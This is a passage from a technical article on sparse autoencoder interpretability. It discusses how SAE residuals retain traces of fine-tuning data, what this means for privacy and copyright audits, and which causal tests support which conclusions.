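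The residual also beat the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, across six architecture families. Differences in vector length, document length and word counts did not explain the pattern, and a test with shuffled labels did not undermine it. This is good evidence that SAEs can leave traces of fine-tuning data out of their dictionaries. This may happen because fine-tuning shifts activations in directions that were rare or absent in the SAE's training data.

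The detectors don't show that the model uses these traces to recite a document or do anything else. Suppose fine-tuning adds a small vector cw to the activation for every document in the fine-tuning set. A probe along w can identify these documents perfectly, but if later layers are insensitive to w, removing it doesn't change the output. To show that the model uses the trace to recite a document, researchers would have to change the residual along w and find that the model became more or less likely to reproduce the document.

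For a privacy audit, though, the information matters even if the model never uses it. A common way to edit an SAE feature is to change its coefficient and add the old residual back:

x′ = x̂_edited + e

Anyone who still has the residual e can run the same detector on it and get the same score as before. An auditor who looks only at the SAE's atoms could wrongly conclude that the edit removed the evidence. Dropping e would remove this part of the evidence but also cause the damage seen in substitution tests. A better audit would train detectors on the reconstruction, the residual and the full edited activation, and repeat the test at later layers.

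Successful detection is not conclusive evidence about training data either. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) used SAEs to guide paraphrases that changed the wording of training documents but kept their meaning. Existing membership tests became less accurate when models were fine-tuned on these paraphrases. Detectors based on the residual should be tested the same way, because a detector that relies on exact wording would miss a paraphrased copy.

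### Choosing a test

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with its reconstruction | The model's output depends on keeping the residual | Whether the residual contains needed information or only keeps the activation normal |
| Compare the SAE error with realistic noise of the same length | The error is more harmful than a typical change of that size | Which part of the error does the harm, and on which tasks |
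| Replace error nodes with their averages | The behaviour depends on how the residual varies between inputs | What the residual represents, and whether other parts compensated |
| Restore later features after ablating the residual | Much of the damage passes through those features | Whether the residual contained earlier versions of them |
| Insert a residual from a contrasting input | The model can use information in the residual that distinguishes the inputs | Whether one feature or many contain that information |
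| Train a probe on the residual | The property is decodable from the residual | Whether the model uses it |
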